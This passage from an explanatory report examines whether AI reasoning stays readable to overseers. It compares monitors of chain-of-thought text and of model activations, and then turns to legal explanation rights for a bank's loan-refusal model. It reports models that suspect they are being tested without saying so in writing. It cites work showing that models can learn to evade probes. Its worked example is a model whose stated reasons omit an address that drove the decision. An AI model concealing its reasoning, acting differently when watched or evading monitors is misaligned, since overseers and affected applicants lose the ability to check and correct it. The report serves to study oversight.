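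Another difficulty is that a method may capture only part of a model's computation. In July 2026, Anthropic described a set of word-linked patterns in Claude's activations that it calls the J-space. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". A monitor that reads these patterns might therefore detect deliberate planning, but it would miss much of the model's other computation, including simple recall. It might also miss an association between a postcode and unpaid loans.

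### The DiffusionGemma audit

Google DeepMind's audit of DiffusionGemma is the most encouraging attempt so far to read a model that reasons partly outside text. Engels and colleagues investigated whether the vectors that DiffusionGemma passes between steps should count as readable. The model's opaque serial depth is barely above that of the ordinary Gemma model if they do, but far above it if they don't.

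Researchers replaced each vector with a version built from only a few likely tokens. Keeping the eight most likely tokens at each position, or every token with a probability above 3 per cent, preserved the model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests. On average, then, the rest of the information in the vectors was unnecessary.

Next, they used 800 prompts from real users to check whether the remaining tokens made sense. With the 3 per cent rule, more than 85 per cent of the tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up at that position or nearby, even in the first steps. The eight-token rule kept many unrelated tokens, some of which could in principle carry hidden reasoning.

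On the public part of OpenAI's monitorability tests, DiffusionGemma scored about as well as Gemma despite writing shorter chains of thought. The comparison is incomplete because the researchers dropped five test sets on which at least one model barely reacted to the change being tested, and another on which DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. Most of DiffusionGemma's answers also filled several canvases, which it writes in order, so the tests provide little evidence about reasoning within a single canvas.

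Some of that reasoning does disappear. In one experiment, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence in which each term depended on earlier ones, and to replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". Sometimes the model wrote the 3, used it to calculate later terms, and only then replaced it. The answer depended on that 3, but it was visible only in saved drafts. Saved drafts could also show whether a model assessing loan applications had settled on "refuse" before it filled in its reasons, although storing and checking every draft would make monitoring more expensive.

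The audit succeeded partly because DiffusionGemma's vectors are blends of ordinary tokens, which keeps them close to words. Coconut's raw activations are not restricted in this way. Engels and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make a future diffusion model's vectors harder to read.

### Patterns that look like reasoning

Reading the internal states of models like Coconut and CODI has already misled researchers. In earlier studies, Coconut's continuous thoughts appeared to carry out a search, representing several possible routes through a network of facts at first and then giving increasing weight to the right one. Researchers had also decoded the intermediate results of arithmetic problems in CODI.

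Aswal and colleagues repeated these readings on control models. A control that used filler tokens instead of continuous thoughts showed the same apparent search. On arithmetic, its filler positions contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did. A Coconut model trained with its stages partly mixed up showed the opposite search pattern but still solved 96 per cent of the network problems.

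To find out whether the thoughts mattered, the researchers transplanted activations between runs. They ran a model on one problem, then on another with a different answer, and copied selected activations from the first run into the second. They measured how far this moved the output back towards the first answer:

recovery = 1 − (distance from the first output after the transplant) / (distance before it)

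A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means no effect. On the network problems, transplanting the thoughts did almost nothing, while transplanting the prompt's activations restored the answer. On arithmetic, transplanting all the thoughts together worked best for both Coconut and CODI. Removing CODI's thoughts cut its arithmetic score from 41.8 to 25.6 per cent, but removing the thoughts of the Coconut model with mixed-up training raised its score from 30.8 to 39.1 per cent.

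The paper recommends treating latent thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". If someone decoded "debt ratio too high" from a loan model's thoughts, they would still need a transplant or a similar experiment to show that this thought contributed to the loan's refusal. The tested models were tiny, but experiments on models of any size need controls.

### Monitoring with and without written reasoning

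In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (August 2026) directly compared monitors of explicit and latent reasoning. They used three versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters. One wrote out its reasoning. The other two reasoned in continuous thoughts, one using CODI and the other using SIM-CoT, a variant that trains each thought to correspond to a written step.

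Some prompts included a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". The monitor had to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers first trained the models to rely on hints, because some models otherwise ignored them.

The table gives AUROC scores for mathematics and common-sense questions. "Familiar" questions come from the same dataset as the monitor's training data, and "new" questions come from a different dataset. The familiar scores are calculated from the published changes, so they may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

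| Model and what the monitor reads | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Common sense, familiar | Common sense, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning: text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning: activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI: answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI: thoughts decoded into text | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI: activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
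| SIM-CoT: activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, written reasoning often revealed when a hint had changed the model's answer, because the answer contradicted the last calculation in 79 per cent of those cases, compared with 4 per cent otherwise. Common-sense questions produced fewer contradictions because a model can find a plausible argument for almost any answer. On those questions, a probe on the activations detected the hint's influence better than the written reasoning did, but its advantage shrank on new questions, and for SIM-CoT it did little better than chance.

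Loan decisions probably resemble the common-sense questions, since most files contain reasons for both approval and refusal. If so, a probe might detect an improper influence better than a monitor that reads the text. But the developer would have to test the probe on the bank's files, and test it again when the bank's products or customers changed.

The experiment does not show what would happen in a frontier model. The models were small and did not use recurrent depth, and the hint always gave the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that models can learn to evade probes. A developer that penalises whatever a probe detects therefore runs the same risk as one that penalises bad thoughts in the text.

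### Will internals replace text?

After the news about Astra in September, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that interpretability-based monitoring would be at least as good as chain-of-thought monitoring in every respect within a year. Roon added that this was not the position of OpenAI's alignment team. Greenblatt did not expect strong, working interpretability that soon. He thought monitoring a model's internals might still work better than monitoring its chain of thought within a year, but only because the chain of thought had lost almost all its value.

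Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who helped write the DiffusionGemma audit, objected to the idea that interpretability makes legible reasoning unnecessary. He called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability and said losing it would be "a major tragedy".

If a developer announced that its internal monitor now outperforms its text monitor, that would be consistent with both forecasts. The absolute scores would show which was right. Suppose the text monitor scores 0.70 today and the internal monitor scores 0.50. If the internal monitor rises to 0.75, oversight has improved. If it stays at 0.50 while the text monitor falls to 0.40, the internal monitor now scores higher, but oversight is worse than before.

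The evidence so far favours Greenblatt's view. The probes' best results come from small models with a planted behaviour, and reading activations did not help explain natural behaviour in larger models. But NLAs appeared only in May 2026, and the tools may improve quickly.

Written reasoning also helps researchers find errors in the tools meant to replace it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was in a test. They read descriptions from 50 random tokens in each response. Suspicion appeared in more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 test suites, and on seven of those the model never mentioned it in writing. But in a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model had written down, and the researchers knew it had missed something only because they could read the text.

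### What a regulator or judge could check

An NLA's output is tempting evidence for a regulator or a court because it is easy to read. Suppose an expert presents a description according to which the loan model distrusts people from the applicant's neighbourhood. A judge cannot tell from the sentence alone whether it has any basis in the model's computation, but can ask how many descriptions the expert generated.

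If each description had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such a claim by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false claim would be about 5 per cent in 50 descriptions (1 − 0.999^50) and 63 per cent in 1,000. Mistakes at neighbouring tokens are probably related, so the real figures would differ. Even so, one damning sentence picked from a long transcript is weak evidence.

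The regulator can check a probe or a claimed mechanism without understanding the model's activations. For a probe, it can ask for the catch rate and false alarm rate on files like the bank's for which the testers already knew the answer. For a claimed mechanism, it can ask the developer to predict what altering the relevant activations will do, and have a second team with access to the model run the experiment.

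The simplest check needs no access to the model's internals. The bank can run the applicant's file 100 times with her real address and 100 times with another, and compare the number of refusals. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, at about one to two dollars. The specialists whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations to be faithful and simple, and a large difference in refusals would meet both requirements better than a list of features. The test would not show how the model used the address, and the bank could run it only while the developer still offered the same version of the model.

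## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The applicant can ask the bank why it refused her, though she cannot run experiments on its model. What the bank must tell her depends on where she lives and, in some places, on how much of the decision the bank left to the model.

### When software makes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank may still let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if she explicitly consents, or if a law allows it. In the first two cases, she can give her own view, contest the decision, and ask for a person at the bank to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) also lets her ask for "meaningful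 information about the logic involved".

In the loan example, the model only makes a recommendation and a loan officer can overrule it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, which was its first opportunity to interpret Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and left the decisions to lenders. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the loan refusal.

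Under a narrower reading, the applicant might not have got an explanation from either company. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA could have replied that it had not refused anyone a loan.

By the same logic, a loan officer's signature probably does not take the bank outside Article 22 if officers almost always follow the model's recommendation. If the bank's records showed that officers departed from it in only 3 of 1,000 cases, the bank would struggle to argue that they were making the decisions themselves.

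### What counts as an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court set out what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because her creditworthiness was too low according to Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score indicating very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

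An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought the company should give her the formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation.

The CJEU held instead that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The explanation has to let her understand which of her personal data the process used, and the complexity of the process does not excuse the company from giving one. For a credit profile, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data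 would have changed the result.

The CJEU's ruling settles much of the dispute that followed the GDPR's adoption over whether it contains a right to explanation. The legal scholars Selbst and Powles had argued in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that it does, and that courts should interpret the right by what people need in order to exercise their other rights. The court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" and tied it to the right to contest the decision. But it also accepted that the kind of answer proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which had denied that the right existed, might be enough.

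The word "actually" matters most for language models. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation did not match the result the operator had relied on, and the Court said that if the national court confirmed this, the company would have to explain how it had reached that result. A bank that copies a plausible reason from a model's chain of thought could end up in the same position. The explanation could also be too long. A few hundred words of plain reasoning might be concise enough, but thousands of words of intermediate calculations would be much like the description of every step that the Court found inadequate.

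### How the Court weighs trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from saying more. Austrian law supported this, because it generally denied people access to information about themselves if disclosure would compromise a business secret.

The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a general rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much of it the company must disclose to the person. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data.

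This works well when the company holds the secret, as a credit agency does. The bank in the example cannot hand over its developer's source code or a chain of thought it has never seen. However, Article 58 of the GDPR lets the authority demand information both from the organisation that decides how to use personal data and from processors, which handle the data on its behalf. A developer that runs the model for the bank is probably a processor, so the authority could ask it for the raw reasoning. If the model had reasoned in its activations, the developer could supply only numbers, and the authority would need much more help to interpret them.

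### Pending changes in the EU

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft of the member states' first compromise had dropped this change.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* summarises the position without mentioning Article 22. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Parliament expects to settle its position in February, after which the two sides can negotiate. Until the two sides agree, the existing articles and the Court's interpretation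 of them apply.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, which the AI Act Service Desk reproduces, creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer makes based on output from certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The applicant could ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, without having to show that the software decided alone. The right therefore covers a case that the GDPR may miss, in which a loan officer seriously considers the model's recommendation and then makes up their own mind.

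Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, which is partly why an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that its practical impact may be limited. Article 86 also covers nobody until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply, as the Commission explained in slides that the Council of the EU circulated as *Omnibus VII* (2025). For credit assessment, that will be in December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

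### Refused credit in the United States

In the United States, the applicant has the same rights whether a person or a program refused the loan. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The reasons must be the principal ones and must describe factors the lender actually considered. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

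These notices can still be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B says that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The only reason an applicant receives could be "Excessive obligations in relation to income", which is listed on the model form.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying that its model is too complex to understand. An agency can withdraw such guidance, but the statute itself requires lenders to give specific reasons.

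California has gone further on paper. In September 2025, the state approved its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making, which let people ask how a system processed their information, what output it produced about them and how the business used that output. Businesses that already use such systems for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover lending, but only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a human reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Unlike in the EU, a business may leave trade secrets out of its answer without first showing them to an authority.

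The rules would probably not help this applicant even if she lived in California. The state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and that information includes most of what people give a bank when they apply for a personal loan. Someone applying for a business loan might have a better chance.

| Source of the right | When it applies | What the person can demand | Position in December 2026 |
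|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Significant decisions made solely by software, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied; in most cases, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems, even if a person decides | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | No practical effect until December 2027 |
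| US credit law | Any refusal of credit | The specific, principal reasons | In force |
| California's automated-decision rules | Significant decisions without real human involvement; most personal bank loans are exempt | The system's logic, its output about the person and how the business used it | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |

### The refusal from a scoring model

Suppose the applicant earns €2,800 a month, pays €900 a month on existing loans and has missed two payments in the past year. These figures and the ones that follow are invented. A conventional scoring model might use the formula

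score = 200 + (0.1 × monthly income) − (0.2 × monthly loan payments) − (30 × missed payments)

The bank approves applicants who score at least 250. She scores 200 + 280 − 180 − 60 = 240, so it refuses her.

The bank can say exactly what would have changed the result. She would have received the loan with monthly payments of €850, with an income of €2,900, or with one missed payment instead of two. The bank can also truthfully say that the score did not use her address, because the formula does not include it.

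One method in the official commentary for choosing the reasons in a US notice is to compare her points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. Suppose those applicants average 230 points for income, −140 for loan payments and −30 for missed payments. She has 50 more points than they do for income, 40 fewer for loan payments and 30 fewer for missed payments. The notice would therefore give her loan payments as the first reason and her missed payments as the second. It would not mention her income, even though another €100 a month would have got her the loan. The European answer might be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to do next, while one who suspects unfair treatment might learn more from the US notice.

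### The refusal from a model with a chain of thought

Now suppose the bank uses a language model. Under the bank's lending policy, the model should normally refuse a loan if the applicant's total loan payments, including the new ones, would exceed 40 per cent of income. The new loan would cost €320 a month, so the applicant's payments would take up (900 + 320) / 2,800 = 43.6 per cent of her income. In its chain of thought, the model calculates this percentage, finds no grounds for an exception and recommends refusal, without mentioning her address.

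The bank could copy this reasoning into its letter. The figures would be right and the policy does contain the ceiling, but the bank would not know whether the ceiling led the model to recommend refusal. To find out, it runs her original file 100 times, then several altered versions 100 times each.

| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 84 |
| Existing loan payments of €810 instead of €900 | 82 |
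| Existing loan payments of €790 | 35 |
| No missed payments | 76 |
| Address in another district | 58 |

Existing payments of €800 would put the applicant exactly at the 40 per cent ceiling. Refusals barely change when her payments fall from €900 to €810, but drop sharply between €810 and €790. This is good evidence that the model applied the policy. If refusals had fallen steadily as her payments fell, the model would probably have been treating debt as a general drawback, and a letter that gave the ceiling as the reason would have been misleading.

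The address also matters. Moving her to another district reduces refusals by 26 percentage points, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 100 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 100) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 points either way. The model seems to make exceptions to the ceiling more readily for people who live elsewhere. For missed payments, the difference is 8 points and the margin is 11, so the bank cannot yet say whether they counted. It would need almost 500 runs of each version to reduce that margin to 5 points.

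The bank can therefore truthfully tell her that her payments would have exceeded the ceiling, that existing payments below €800 would probably have changed the result, and that her address made a refusal more likely. It can't tell her whether the address changed the result in her case. As with the branch manager's note, the test shows roughly how many refusals depended on the address, but not which ones.

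Few banks would want to send that letter, since it could easily lead to a discrimination complaint. A bank that runs the test before adopting the model can correct the problem instead of having to admit it later. For example, it could remove addresses from the files and check whether other details still reveal the district.

### The refusal from a model with latent reasoning

When a model reasons in continuous thoughts, the bank has no reasoning to copy into its letter. The bank can still produce the same table, because the experiment needs only files and recommendations, and send the same truthful letter.

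The bank would find it harder to decide what to test. If the file contained 30 facts that could each be changed separately, testing each one would take 3,100 runs, including 100 of the original file. Testing every pair would add 435 combinations and 43,500 runs. A chain of thought narrows the search. In this example, it would have led the bank to test the loan payments, but not the address.

Mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose €400 of the €900 were transfers to the applicant's sister that the model had wrongly counted as loan payments. Her true share would then be (500 + 320) / 2,800 = 29.3 per cent, well below the ceiling. If the chain of thought listed the transfers as a loan, a loan officer could notice the mistake in seconds. With latent reasoning, tests could show that the transfers affected the recommendation, but only if somebody thought to change them. Even then, the result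 would not show how the model had interpreted them.

The bank could avoid this problem by using the model only to list the payments it classifies as loans, and using ordinary software to add them up and apply the ceiling. The list would accurately show what determined the result, even if nobody understood how the model had compiled it, and the applicant could correct it as she would any other form. But the bank could no longer use the model to decide when to make an exception, which may be why it wanted a language model.

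### Whether these rights need legible reasoning

The best argument that they do concerns the right to contest a decision. The CJEU reasoned that people cannot challenge a decision effectively if they cannot understand why it was made. In the example, one line of the chain of thought would give the applicant a winning objection. She may also have a right to see that line. The Court said that a person could use the right of access to obtain the credit profile a company had produced about them, and a model's written reasoning about the applicant's finances is arguably personal data too. But applying the ruling to a chain of thought would be new, and the developer might claim that the chain of thought is a trade secret.

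Controlled changes to an application may not be enough to explain a decision to the applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, points out that changing one input may not correspond to anything a person can actually do. If the applicant takes a better-paid job to raise her income, the bank might mark her down for having just changed employer. The bank might also replace the model before she applies again.

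Two other legal scholars, Babic and Cohen, argued in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023) that rationales generated after the fact for an opaque model are not necessarily the real reasons for its outputs. They were criticising methods that approximate one model with another. A chain of thought is better evidence than such a rationale, but it can still omit something that affected the output, as it did in the hint experiments and as it does here with the applicant's address.

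This second argument is stronger on what the law requires. The Court requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and only tests like the bank's can show whether the written reasons meet that standard. The tests work equally well on a model that writes no reasons, so the right to an explanation, as the Court interprets it, does not depend on legible reasoning.

A chain of thought can still be useful evidence. The fact that it doesn't mention the address doesn't prove that the address had no effect, but anyone with the bank statements can check whether the transfers were loan payments, as it states. The developer could also correct that line, let the model continue from there and see whether it still recommended refusal. If the reasoning were latent, the applicant would lose the easiest way to discover that the bank had got her finances wrong, even though her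 legal right would be unchanged.

The loss would be greatest in an old case. Suppose she complains two years later, when nobody can rerun her file because the developer has withdrawn that version of the model. She probably has only the letter if the reasoning was latent, whereas a chain of thought kept by the bank or the developer would give her an imperfect record of how the model assessed her.

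## What operators of high-risk systems must be able to understand

The applicant can demand an explanation only after the bank has refused her. The EU's AI Act, which classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, also sets duties that start before any refusal. They are meant to ensure that the companies that build and run high-risk systems understand them well enough to catch their mistakes. None of these duties mentions a chain of thought, and a company can meet most of them if it knows how well its system works and where it fails.

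### Dates and missing standards

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force six days before that date and postponed them. Unlike the GDPR amendments proposed in the same package, this regulation is already law. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

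A system already on the market or in use before the date the rules apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the bank started using its loan model in November 2027, it could keep using it without meeting these requirements. Switching to a model that reasons in its activations would probably end the exemption, because the bank's earlier tests would no longer describe the system.

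The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company following a harmonised standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities start by assuming it has met the duties the standard covers. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards website, lists a finished standard for quality management, but those for logging, transparency and human oversight are still in development. The logging draft, part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European standards body CEN, went out for comment in May 2026, and CEN plans to publish it in May 2027.

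To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that they could skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation went well, and deal with comments in the next version. If they do this for the logging standard, its first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already found.

### Documentation and instructions

Five articles determine most of what a company has to know about its system.

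| Article | What the company must do | What it needs to understand |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The provider writes technical documentation that demonstrates compliance | Design, test results and limits |
| 12 | The provider builds in automatic logging | Which events could point to a risk |
| 13 | The provider makes outputs interpretable and supplies instructions | Accuracy, known risks and how to read an output |
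| 14 | The provider makes effective human oversight possible | Enough about an output to notice when it is wrong |
| 26 | The deployer assigns trained staff, monitors the system and keeps the logs it controls | Whether the system works as the instructions describe |

The documentation under Article 11 must include the system's general logic and main design choices. A provider can describe these without tracing any individual decision. For example, the provider could state that a language model receives the loan file and the lending policy, then reasons in continuous thoughts before making a recommendation. An authority would then know that the reasoning was latent, but not what it contained.

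In the European Commission's edition of the Act, *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe any features that help explain an output "where applicable", so a system without such features does not automatically break the rule.

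The Act's preamble is more demanding than Article 13. *Recital 72*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. That could support a stricter reading of Article 13, but a preamble cannot add a duty that the article lacks.

What an operator needs to know depends on what counts as the system's output. If the bank's system produced only "approve" or "refuse", a loan officer would need to know how often it was wrong, and for which applicants. But it also drafts a letter giving a reason, so the officer needs to know how often the stated reason is the real one. In the bank's tests, the applicant's address made a refusal more likely, but the model's reasoning mentioned only her debts. Instructions that gave only the accuracy of the recommendations would leave the officer too confident in the letter.

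On this reading, Article 13 would require the provider to test its system's explanations, whether or not the model writes out its reasoning. The article doesn't apply yet, so no court has ruled on this.

### The loan officer's job

Article 14 provides the best argument for legible reasoning. It requires that the people who oversee a system be able to notice anomalies, interpret outputs correctly, override them and stop the system. It mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what can help them, but doesn't specify a tool, and it limits the whole requirement to what is "appropriate and proportionate".

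*Article 26* requires the bank to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The bank can meet its general duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules in EU financial services law.

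An officer can override a wrong recommendation only after spotting the error. Suppose the model again mistakes transfers to the applicant's sister for loan payments. If it lists the payments it counted, the officer might check them in 2 minutes, but assessing the file from scratch might take 20. At 30 files a day, the work would take one hour with the list and ten without it. A bank that bought the system to save those ten hours would be tempted to let officers approve recommendations they had not properly checked.

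Besides limiting the model to listing payments, the bank could make the check practical by having officers reassess a random tenth of the files. The sample would give a fair estimate of the error rate, but it would catch only about one wrong refusal in ten.

Readable reasoning can also make oversight worse. Article 14 requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A chain of thought that applies the debt ceiling correctly but doesn't mention the address gives the officer a good reason to agree with a recommendation that depended partly on the address. Before claiming that reading the chain of thought made oversight effective, the bank would need to know how often the reasoning helps officers catch mistakes and how often it misleads them.

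### Is a chain of thought a log?

*Article 12* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. These are events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, or let the deployer monitor the system's operation. The article sets minimum contents for these records, such as the times of use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record.

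The draft standard defines an event as a "change of states of any type". Read literally, this definition covers every token a model writes. It also covers every change in the model's activations, which no company could realistically store. The draft's examples are changes in inputs, accuracy, security status and data quality.

Its definition of traceability is more useful. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For the loan system, this probably means recording the model version, the application file, any credit report the model requested, its recommendation and the officer's decision, none of which shows why the model recommended refusal.

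The argument for logging the chain of thought rests on the duty to record events that help identify risks. A remark in it about the applicant's neighbourhood may be the only sign of discrimination in the file. If the provider monitors the reasoning, an alarm is clearly an event, and it would be hard to investigate without the passage that triggered it. Under CEN's draft, the provider chooses a level of traceability based on the hazards it has identified. If the possible harm is irreversible, the logs have to last until someone can identify and attribute it.

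Article 12 therefore does not require a model to write a chain of thought, and it probably does not make every chain of thought a log. But if a system's automatic logs include the reasoning, Article 26 requires the deployer to keep it for at least six months, provided the logs are "under their control". Providers have a matching duty under Article 19.

A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers and logs everything would have to keep the full reasoning. A bank that uses a commercial model through an interface might receive only a summary of the reasoning. The raw text would then stay with the developer, who may have no duty under these articles to keep it. Two banks could therefore make the same decision in the same way but have very different records of it.

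Logs kept for only six months would not help an applicant who complains after two years. Banks must keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law, which may require longer storage. But reasoning about a person's finances is probably personal data, and data protection law does not allow a company to keep personal data indefinitely just in case it proves useful.

### Building on a model whose reasoning is hidden

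The bank is a deployer, but it may also be the provider of the high-risk system. Under *Article 25*, a company that gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's obligations. A bank would do this if it added its lending policy to a general assistant and used it to assess loans. It would then have to write the documentation and make human oversight possible for a model whose raw reasoning it has never seen.

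The Act requires the original provider to help, and Article 25, as amended in July, specifies that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. However, the original provider does not have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank that ignored such a restriction would have all of a provider's duties without any right to help.

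If the bank builds its own system around a model, it and the model's developer must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the bank needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The July amendments made breaches of either cooperation duty punishable by fines.

The Act does not specify what these agreements should contain. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) warns that this uncertainty could discourage investment, and that suppliers might withhold their products from high-risk uses if they consider the obligations excessive. The paper comes from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in narrow obligations.

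The bank could ask for the raw chain of thought, arguing that its loan officers can't oversee the system without it. The developer could reply that the raw text isn't "necessary" because the bank can comply by testing the system, and could also cite trade secrets. As a compromise, the developer could run a monitor over the raw reasoning, report alarms to the bank and keep the text of flagged cases for the authorities. The bank would also want advance notice of any change to the model, because a new version could make its tests out of date.

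The assistance has to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which could weaken the bank's position over time. While leading models still write out much of their reasoning, the bank can argue that it is reasonable to ask for access to it. If most of them reasoned in their activations instead, a developer could truthfully answer that it had no readable reasoning to share.

Longer supply chains make agreement harder. Schnurr describes customers who reach a model through a cloud company and have no contract with its developer. An AI agent may also call a search engine or another web service. The operator of that service may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system, let alone have signed an agreement.

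### Could these rules keep Astra out of the EU?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Stack suggested that its lower monitorability "may be a sticking point for EU organisations" that wanted to try it. The article cited the AI Act's ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques and its logging rules for high-risk systems.

The ban on manipulation was already in force, but it concerns what a system does to people. A model may manipulate people or never do so, whether or not its reasoning is legible. Lower monitorability does not itself violate the ban, but it could make a violation harder to detect.

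The logging rules offer even less support. They will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and only to high-risk systems, so they will not affect a company that uses Astra to write marketing copy. A bank that uses Astra for loans will have to log events, but it can do so regardless of how the model reasons. Articles 11 to 14 and 26 set no minimum level of monitorability.

Astra could still be a poor choice for the bank. If its reasoning summaries were missing as often for loan files as in AISI's long cyber tests, officers could not rely on the summaries to check recommendations, and the bank would have to show that its officers could oversee the system by other means. That would make compliance more expensive but would not amount to a ban. The Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models apply to OpenAI itself.

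### How US bank supervisors approach models

US supervisors have published guidance on the risks of banks' models since 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other federal banking agencies issued the current version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the earlier guidance in April and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a conventional credit score built from repayment data, but not a language model that does the same job. The agencies leave each bank to decide on suitable controls for such a model under its own risk management. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported that the agencies planned to ask for public input on generative and agentic AI.

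Unlike the duty to give refused applicants specific reasons, the guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

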